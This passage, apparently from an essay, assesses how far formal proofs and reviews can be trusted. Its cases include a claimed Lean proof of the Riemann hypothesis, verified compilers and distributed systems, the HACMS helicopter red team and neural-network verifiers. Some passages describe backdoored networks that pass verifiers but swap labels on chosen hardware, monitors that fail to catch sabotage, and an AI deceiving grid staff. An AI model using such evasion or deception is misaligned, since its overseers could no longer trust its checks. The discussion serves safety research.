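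Lean Pool takes a middle course, relying on linters and language models for review, and has grown much faster than Mathlib. Ilin counted 3.2 million lines in Lean Pool in September 2026, and about two months later its *lean-pool* gave a total of 14.9 million. Mathlib took more than a year to grow from 1.9 million lines to 2.3 million. Ilin is concerned about Mathlib's slower growth and blames strict human review, but that review is a good reason to prefer Mathlib for someone who needs to trust a definition.

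Rules that keep out careless contributors can also keep out useful ones. The graduate student in the earlier example did not use the company's software and had no record of contributing to it, so a maintainer who read reports from users first might never have reached hers. Projects that publish formal proofs can avoid this by asking anyone who reports a misformalisation to include a short Lean proof that the statement allows something it should not, such as a dangerous command running without approval. The kernel can check the proof in seconds, whoever or whatever wrote it. A maintainer still has to decide whether the consequence matters, but won't have to read pages of explanation to find out whether it follows from the statement.

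### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious errors. The article also reports on an AI search for counterexamples in preprints, which found nothing wrong in 36% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 61% of 137 papers from August and September. The share with a major error, one that would require reworking a central claim, fell from 6% to 1.5%.

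The most likely explanation is that authors are using AI to correct their papers before other people see them. This is good news about the errors that AI can find, but the figures are very weak evidence about the errors it can't find. If the author and the reviewer use similar models, both may find no errors in a paper that still contains just as many of the errors that both miss.

Lean Pool kept records of its AI reviews, but they do not show how accurate the reviews were. Most of the reports approved the submission. In 69 cases the archive has two reports on the same pull request, and the verdicts agreed in 37. Verdicts may have differed because the code or the reviewing model changed between the two reports, and an author who fixes a fault should get a different verdict. In none of these cases are both reports known to cover the same version. Nobody independently checked whether the verdicts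 were right. The maintainers had switched the service off by 21 September 2026, so its reports give no assurance about later additions.

Tau Ceti has a prototype in which human and AI judges compare two reviews and decide which is more useful. These comparisons could help the project choose between models and rubrics, but they might not expose a mistake that every reviewer missed, because neither review would mention it.

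Formal Conjectures uses AI in a way that depends less on the AI's judgement. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, regularly tries to prove and disprove the repository's statements. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, and people inspect the results. If AlphaProof disproves a theorem that mathematicians proved long ago, the formal statement is almost certainly wrong. If it proves a famous open problem in a few lines, the statement is probably too weak. The method misses faulty statements that are too hard for AlphaProof to settle. An AI reviewer could search for counterexamples to the definition of "resists" in the same way, and people could check any it found without having to trust the AI.

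### What an empty issue tracker means

An issue tracker may have no reports because careful readers found nothing wrong, because nobody read the work, or because people found faults and didn't report them. As the formula for undetected flaws implies, an empty tracker supports a claim only to the extent that somebody would probably have reported a flaw if there had been one.

A busy tracker is not much better evidence of scrutiny. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, says open-source maintainers now receive more security reports than ever, often with AI-written fixes attached. Neil suspects many of the senders have never used the software and want a record of contributions to show employers. The maintainers in Vanderose's study usually gave no reason for closing a pull request, so later readers of the tracker could not tell whether anyone had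 looked at the code.

Download figures show that people are using a project, but people can download a definition without reading it. Reuse is better evidence that they have read it, because someone who builds on a definition in a new proof has to understand it to some extent and may notice if it behaves strangely. A list of the later projects that used a theorem, and of any problems they ran into, would therefore be more informative than a download count.

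Named reviewers are even more informative, provided the record lists what they read. Before Formal Conjectures opened in May 2025, six outside experts, including Kevin Buzzard and Jason Rute, audited its general design and first set of problems. Their audit strongly supports the statements they saw. The repository has grown steadily since then, so a reader who noticed their names but not the date might think they had checked all 7,559 statements.

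Even a popular project with good reviewers can have many faults that nobody has reported. The 291 corrections at Formal Conjectures amount to about 4% of its statements. But when its maintainers audited all 100 statements in a fixed set from an early release, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these differed only slightly and were no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak. At that rate, about 1,060 statements in the whole repository would have been wrong at some point, more than three times the number corrected. The real figure could be quite different, because the set contained no open problems and some of its faults were already among the 291. The audit is still a much better guide to the error rate than the list of corrections, because it covered statements that nobody had complained about.

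Maintainers can also test how well their reviewers find mistakes by planting errors in a private copy of the repository. If they plant 20 in the definitions and the reviewers find 15, the reviewers probably catch about three quarters of mistakes of that kind. If the same reviewers found no genuine faults, a reader who was 80% confident in the statement beforehand could then be 94% confident. If they had found only two of the planted errors and no genuine faults, the issue tracker would look the same, but the reader could be only 82% confident.

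These estimates depend on how realistic the planted errors are. A missing minus sign is easier to spot than a definition of "resists" that omits cut connections, so people who plant only simple mistakes will overestimate their reviewers. The public history of Formal Conjectures is a source of realistic errors. Its maintainers have documented many of the misformalisations that experienced people wrote and others later corrected. Someone could give an AI reviewer the faulty versions mixed with sound statements, then publish how many errors it caught and how often it raised a false alarm. Recent corrections would be the fairest test, because a model may have seen the older ones during training.

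## A worked case: checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

In November 2026, volunteers checked a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, using most of the methods described so far. Checking a proof of such a significant result usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that the zeta function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

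Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. On 20 November he put it online as Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The main file ends with five theorems. Two state the Riemann hypothesis in slightly different words, and three state a more general result about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

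### The first day

The most detailed public log is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. He updated it as each check finished.

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check completed |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepted every compiled file on a second pass |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepted the exported proof, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
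| 21:19 | con-leche accepted the exported proof, after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and matched its five theorems to the intended statements |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean accepted every compiled file |

The five theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical, so the proof did not rely on a doctored version of the library.

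Some checkers did not produce a result at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support one of the types in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. Lean4lean could not finish five files until he raised its step limit. None of the programs rejected any part of the proof.

Compiling the code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report. Sutherland published his export, a file of about 62 gigabytes, so that other people could run checkers without compiling anything. He also published the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone who compiled the source could compare the hash of their own export with his.

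In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers declared "full confidence" in the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, 21 hours after Sutherland finished compiling. They also answered each of Xena's four questions about Lean code. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Someone had also put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and both Comparator and con-leche confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

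The identical files show that no single faulty or compromised computer produced the result. They would not reveal a fault in the export program, since everyone used the same one. But such a fault could not have affected lean4lean or the second pass of Lean's kernel, which read the compiled files directly.

The announcement may have been premature in listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Sutherland's run of that kernel on the export was still going the evening before, and Maier reports that it had no result on the morning of 22 November, though another volunteer may have finished sooner. The kernels in the full Comparator run were also still checking the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the Xena post, had said he was waiting for that run. The gap in checking was small, since the official kernel had already accepted the compiled files and other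 kernels had accepted the export.

Volunteers closed another gap by compiling the code again in a sandbox, which produced the same export.

### Checks run with Claude Code

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a second complete check at the University of Waterloo, which finished on 21 November and also used Claude Code. Anthropic's software therefore helped check a proof that an Anthropic employee had produced with Anthropic's model.

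Readers don't have to take the agent's word for the results, because Sutherland published logs, hashes and the commands for repeating the main checks, and Rubinstein published his scripts. Dozens of other people's computers also produced the same file, which could not have happened if the agent had invented a successful run. Claude also wrote much of con-leche, so nanoda and lean4lean provide a useful separate check. Jay mentions two more kernels that accepted the proof, one written in C# and one in Java.

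The first complete Comparator runs on record for the main theorems used a shorter proof. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released this proof on 25 November as a rewrite of the original in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with all six available kernels, and all six had accepted it after five hours. His computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland used the sandbox and got the same result. Because the shorter proof is a rewrite, it is not independent evidence that the original argument works, but it proves the same theorems. An ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in an hour or two.

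### The lines that people had to read

The machines left people with very little to read. Slightly rearranged, Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →               -- s is a zero of the zeta function
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- s is not -2, -4, -6 and so on
    s ≠ 1 →                           -- s is not 1
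    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement and the definitions behind it 16 months before the proof appeared. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The first version of the statement did not exclude 1, and even these specialists needed two readers, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, to point out the danger. If Lean's value there had happened to be 0, 1 would have counted as a zero off the line and the formal statement would have been false.

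The value is about −0.977, so the extra condition makes no difference. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which recounts this history, removes each condition in turn and uses Lean to prove what happens. Without the second condition, for example, −2 is a counterexample.

The three statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the proof, so nobody had vetted them in advance. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that excluding 0 matters, because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. If Alpöge had typed "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", both statements would have been false. The communities' announcement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis.

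Maier reports that the formal proof, combined with an existing formalisation, also yields Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality is easier to read, and a reader who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can examine it instead, because stating it does not require that function.

### A proof that nobody could explain

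On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in order of how well mathematicians had digested them, with the Riemann hypothesis proof last. Alpöge himself wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. He also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

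Volunteers who tried to map the proof found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including many mathematical theories missing from Mathlib. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them, so it can't yet replace the Lean code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

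De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from. Alpöge's code is not yet a proof by that definition. But their objection is about what mathematics is for, and it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Asperti and colleagues had proposed leaving certification to computers and explanation to people. People have barely begun to explain this proof, which took a day to certify.

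For a safety theorem, the lack of an explanation would cause a practical problem. Suppose a company changes its AI system and the old proof no longer compiles. Engineers who understood the proof might see at once whether the change had made the system unsafe or had only broken a minor step. Without that understanding, they would have to ask an AI model for another proof, and if the model failed, they still would not know which had happened.

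### Human reviews of OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with a readable chapter and a Lean proof for each. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine 18 assessments of these chapters that their project had collected by 27 August. Most of the contributors were volunteer mathematicians. The project asked them to state what they had checked, what remained uncertain, any conflicts of interest and how they had used AI, although it did not publish its assessment form until 15 August.

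Every chapter received at least one assessment, and three received only one. The 18 documents are not the work of 18 independent reviewers, and the reviewers did not reconstruct all ten proofs. One reviewer recalculated a central constant in the first chapter and got the same answer, about 0.6044, but did not derive all the estimates the argument needed. Others focused on an argument's structure, its parameters or its match with the Lean statement.

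The reviewers confirmed no errors in the main results. Their most serious objection was that a condition in the sixth chapter appeared to be reversed. They had used text extracted automatically from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar above a symbol, which changed the formula from the probability of failure to the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the one in the chapter, so the reviewers withdrew it. The people checking the Riemann proof avoided this kind of mistake by comparing hashes, which showed that they all had the same file.

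An objection to the eighth chapter remains unresolved. One reviewer asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check, and the other asked for only minor ones. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified, which is more informative than averaging the two opinions.

Later research strengthened the case for some results. A later paper on the problem in the seventh chapter proved a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's version if the two use matching definitions and assumptions. Such work is valuable because its author had their own reason to get the mathematics right. But a favourable first reading can be wrong. In OpenAI's earlier First Proof exercise, one solution that had seemed likely to be correct needed reassessment after criticism from experts and others in the community.

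The audit is a useful record, but its authors openly state that they organised the project and wrote some of the reviews, including the one they withdrew. They do not estimate how likely the reviewers were to find an error if there was one, so it is hard to say how much confidence the clean result deserves.

The doubts about the eighth chapter concern its written argument, and the Lean proof could be sound even if the chapter has a gap. Likewise, if a Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, checking it in Lean does not show whether the written argument is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has this mismatch. Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written argument.

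Readable proofs can also attract fast criticism. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. If they had found none, that would have been much weaker evidence than a kernel's approval, because AI models can miss gaps that a kernel would catch.

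### What a safety theorem would have

The tools that checked the Riemann proof would work equally well on a theorem about AI safety. They are also better than they were a few months earlier, since Breitner had only just created con-leche when the proof appeared. A willing company could publish reproducible files too. For a theorem about a real program, those files would have to include the program. Outsiders could then use its hash to confirm that the theorem was about the version the company released. A company that keeps its program secret could not offer the public this check.

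Experts would probably not have already vetted the statement of a new safety theorem. Alpöge's statements about L-functions are a closer comparison than the Riemann hypothesis, because they came with the proof and someone then had to test them condition by condition. Even those were easier to check than a definition of "resists shutdown" would be. A company could at least publish its definitions several months before its proof, so that critics could attack them before the company had announced a success it would want to defend.

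Public interest is the hardest advantage to reproduce, but the machine checks need little of it. Sutherland completed most of them in an evening, and a company or funder could pay two or three people with suitable computers to do the same. Having many volunteers is more useful for finding mistakes in definitions, as Buzzard and Ellenberg did. The Riemann proof needed little of that work in November because others had already done it. A safety theorem would need a great deal of it and would probably attract far fewer volunteers.

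## Proofs about real systems and the failures they did not cover

The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, so a correct proof settles it. A theorem about a machine settles less, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the machine. All such theorems have the same general form:

> If the model M is accurate and the assumptions A hold, then property P holds.

Suppose a company proves that users of its file server always see the latest version of a file. This property is P. M might be the server's program plus a description of what each instruction does, and A might be the assumption that the network delivers every message exactly once. A kernel can check that P follows from M and A, but not how the network behaves.

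A system with a correct proof can therefore still be unsafe if A is false or if P is not the safety that people wanted. An inaccurate M has the same effect as a false A, since M's accuracy is also an assumption. The software newsletter Computer Things gives a simple example of a badly chosen P. Its function `inc`, whose name suggests that it adds 1, subtracts 1, yet it is still "provably correct" if the specification only asks for a function that turns one whole number into another.

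Each additional assumption also makes it more likely that at least one is false. If a proof depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, there is an 82% chance that all of them are true. The system may still be safe if one is false, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

### Random tests of C compilers

The Csmith tests of CompCert, which one of Lipton's readers cited in defence of verification, help show where the faults in verified software lie. As Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, the testers compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority is usually right, so nobody has to know the correct output in advance. In three years the team reported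 more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.

CompCert was one of the 11, and Csmith found faults in it too. Version 1.6 made this function return 0:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

`1 && x` is always 0 or 1, both greater than −1, so the function should return 1. This fault and five others like it were in CompCert's front end, which prepares the C program for the verified part and had no proof. The main developer responded by extending the proof to cover some of the front end's trickier work.

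Two more bugs came from an inaccurate M. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but CompCert's description of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler could produce instructions that do not exist. The assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into machine code, caught the error.

The clean record of CompCert's verified part is little evidence of how it handles programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, because Csmith could not generate them. Majority voting would also miss a mistake that most compilers shared. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but AI reviewers built on similar models might do so.

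### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system spreads a service over several computers so that it keeps working when one of them fails. The computers follow a set of rules for staying in agreement, called a protocol, which is hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and wrote a program that disrupted the network and the disk. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others.

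They found 16 bugs but none in the protocols.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a way of sending messages that can lose or repeat them |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's theorem did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed |

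Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Others gave users wrong data. In Chapar, a repeated message could restore an old value, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request itself. One Verdi crash occurred in code generated from the verified source. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory, which the proof had treated as unlimited.

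IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the modified program still passed verification. If a bank ran it, a customer whose computer sent a payment request twice might pay twice. IronFleet's developers already knew that the theorem did not cover repeated requests. They did not regard this as a bug, because they understood the standard property they had proved as not including that protection. A theorem that was adequate for the developers could therefore be dangerous for a user who thought the property's name implied it.

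The faulty build tool could have misled people more badly, because it would pass any program, even one with an obviously false assertion. The developers had made an ordinary packaging mistake by shipping a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. This made the prover crash, and the tool did not detect the error message.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Still, the team looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

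The study also suggests an easy way to test a specification. The researchers wrote a tool that damages a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program passes, the theorem does not cover something the program used to do. A company with a theorem about shutdown could make its agent ignore every order and check whether the proof still goes through, as it would have with the engineer's first definition of "resists".

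### A red team aboard a helicopter

The most demanding test involved vehicles. *HACMS*, by the US military's research agency DARPA, describes a programme that paid for software that could withstand hacking. The researchers started with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

Both vehicles used seL4, an operating-system kernel (different from a proof assistant's kernel) that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, proofs in Isabelle show that seL4's 10,000 lines of C meet their specification and that one component can't change or read another's data without permission. The engineers put the camera's software in its own partition so that someone who hacked the camera could not reach the flight controls.

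Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, state their assumptions. They treat every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one to crash the vehicle, so the design does not protect against an attacker who steals that user's identity. They also accept that attackers can always jam the radio. They require the vehicle to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a set procedure if it loses contact.

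The red team were professional testers who had all the source code, designs and analysis results. They broke into the original quadcopter easily and into the original helicopter within an hour. After each of the programme's three phases, they attacked the rebuilt parts and found no vulnerability they could exploit. DARPA gave them six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter. The engineers then gave them full control of the camera's partition, and they could not break out of it. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the experiment in flight with people on board, using rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. The attacks disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

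This was a fairly severe test, since the same team's success against the original software shows that it could find ordinary weaknesses. But the test can't show how much the proofs contributed, because the engineers had also redesigned the software and rewritten much of it in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. DARPA says the quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines "with formal methods", but writing a function in Ivory does not prove that it does the right thing.

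DARPA also says that the hackers in the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more careful, saying that the link between the theorems and the security of the whole vehicle was still informal and that the proofs did not cover information leaks through the timing of events. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.

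Isolation proofs may be the most useful kind for AI safety in the near future. The theorem about the camera's partition does not depend on the software inside, so it would apply equally to an AI agent that nobody understands. A company could put an agent in a partition and prove that everything it sends out goes through a monitor. But the proof would not show that the monitor recognises harmful output. The hacked camera could still send false data to the mission software, which had to check it. Checking the camera's position data is much easier than checking for sabotage in code that an AI agent wrote.

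### Verified code in 2026

More recent tests have mostly found faults in the same places. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean program for compressing files. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method.

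In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the tester removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack it. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code after more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours. It did find that a 156-byte ZIP file could make Lean's runtime write outside its allocated memory, a bug that affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. A similar file could crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

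*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a missing step. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi 2026) identifies gaps between code written in the programming language Rust and the translation of it that people verify, so the translation can be wrong even when every proof about it is right.

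Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who works on libcrux, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan 2026) that no bugs had yet been found in the library's verified code. He wrote this in February, and Kobeissi kept revising Kobeissi's paper until June, so the two accounts may not cover the same findings. Bhargavan also describes an older library, HACL*, which has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found a mistake in a specification. Users found bugs in the connecting code more often.

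A company that publishes a proof should therefore mark exactly where the verified code ends, and outside testers should start there. Testers also need to read the specification, because anyone who trusted the verified part would have missed four of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities.

### Proving that a classifier is robust

AI systems built on neural networks are harder to specify than compilers, because nobody writes down the rules they follow. One property that people can state exactly is local robustness. Let f be a classifier, which gives every input a label, and let x be one particular input, such as a photograph of a stop sign. Then f is locally robust at x, for a chosen distance ε, if

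f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

For an image, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel. The property means that no alteration smaller than ε will change the label.

A verifier can't test every altered image because there are far too many, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose a toy network has one input x and two labels. It computes a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), an operation that real networks use millions of times. It chooses the first label if the margin, 1.5 − a − b, is positive. To prove robustness at 0 for ε = 1, the verifier must show that the margin is positive for every x from −1 to 1.

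| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first row does not prove the property, because the margin might be negative. a and b can never both be 1, but a calculation that treats their ranges separately misses this. The verifier therefore splits the range of x in two and tries again. The margin is positive in both halves, so the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. In a large network, the number of pieces can grow so fast that the verifier runs out of time. Better verifiers track how the quantities depend on one another, so they need fewer splits.

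The verifier's M is usually a network that computes with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds its results. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. A computer using the common 64-bit format can't store 2⁵³ + 1, so it may round it to 2⁵³ and get 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. The order of operations can depend on the hardware, and on some machines it varies from one run to the next.

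*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that a verifier that does not model rounding properly gives no guarantee against a malicious input or network. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity attacked verifiers that do account for rounding in their own calculations. They built networks with hidden parts that react to the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network can behave well in theory but swap its labels on hardware the attacker has chosen. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

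Running the verifier with perfect precision would not help, because the deployed network would still round its calculations. A verifier has to model the actual hardware and software, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder. Another option is to use networks with fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

### A competition that punishes wrong verdicts

Since 2020, the developers of these verifiers have compared them in a yearly competition. Eleven teams took part in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports eight teams the previous year. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, an advanced version of the range-and-split method above,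 followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for correctly reporting that the property holds or for finding a violation, scores nothing if it gives no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. A tool that guessed would have to be right about 94% of the time to break even, so developers have a strong reason to let their tools return "unknown".

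The organisers generally don't know the right answer. When two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions and produces a forbidden output. The organisers run the network on that input to check it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that reported "holds" was wrong.

Rounding complicates this too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a tiny amount, so in principle a verifier could correctly prove a property while a rival received credit for a "counterexample" to it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the conditions exactly and ran every network in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't count against other tools. Ladner and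 colleagues call this a compromise, since a borderline case might give a different result on another computer.

If only one tool claims to have proved a property and every other tool runs out of time, the verdict earns full points even though nobody has checked it. The rules don't require a proof that a separate program could check, as nanoda does for Lean proofs. A "holds" verdict from this competition is therefore only as reliable as the rival tools are at finding counterexamples. The organisers have published their evaluation platform, so outsiders can at least rerun the tests.

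Even a correct verdict covers much less than most people mean by safety. A classifier can be robust and still mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, as long as it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. The result also applies only near the chosen x, so each new photograph needs its own proof. For a chatbot, it is hard even to choose a useful measure of distance between inputs, because adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's text but reverses its meaning.

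### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, a programme for proving claims about what an AI system does to the world. It has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that none will occur.

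If an AI system controlled an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, cables, weather and demand, and the specification might require the daily chance of a blackout to stay below one in a million. The system could propose any action, but the grid would carry out only those with a valid proof, so nobody would need to understand how the system produced them.

Critics reply that this leaves the hard parts to the world model and the specification. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people most fear from AI involve things too complicated to model well enough. For example, a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would need an accurate model of how human bodies react to it. Engineers can model a power grid much better than a human body, but an AI system might persuade or deceive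 the grid's staff, and the proof will not cover that if the world model leaves them out.

Supporters can point out that AI may help write the models and specifications, and that people can start with narrow tasks. The helicopter shows how well a narrow property can work. But it also supports the critics, because the researchers succeeded by choosing properties the vehicle's architecture could enforce and leaving out jamming and stolen identities.

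By 2026 finding a proof had often become the easy part, as the critics expected, because AI models could produce enormous proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI, had planned an eight-figure grant for a new organisation to build AI systems that specialised in using the programme's tools. It cancelled the plan in late 2025 because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply the same abilities, and decided instead to widen the scope of the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Nobody seems to have published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

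Better provers do not make it easier to define "safe". One mathematician who wants to formalise AI safety research concedes that the field still lacks a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system, and finds it harder to come up with the right definitions and conjectures than to prove things about them.

### Which AI safety theorems outsiders have checked

The clearest example of a formalised result in AI safety theory is the debate protocol described at the beginning. In the general form, M is the protocol with its idealised players, A includes the presence of one honest player, and P is the claim that this player will probably get the right answer accepted. Lean's kernel checked the step from M and A to P. Whether training can produce an honest player is a question about A that has to be settled by experiment.

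That code has had little outside review. Apart from Wieser's review and one exchange on the Lean users' chat, no outsider seems to have published a report saying which definitions they compared with the paper and what they concluded. The theorem is short compared with most proofs in this field, so someone who knew Lean and had read the paper could probably write such a report in a few days.

For corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, even the formal proofs seem to be missing. There appears to be no public repository with a machine-checked corrigibility theorem that outsiders have reviewed. The theorems themselves are not always difficult. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell consider an AI system that is unsure whether its plan would help or harm a person. Let u be the plan's value to that person, with a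 negative u meaning harm. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when u is positive, and

average of max(u, 0) ≥ max(average of u, 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. A system with the same goals as the person therefore never does worse by letting the person control the off switch.

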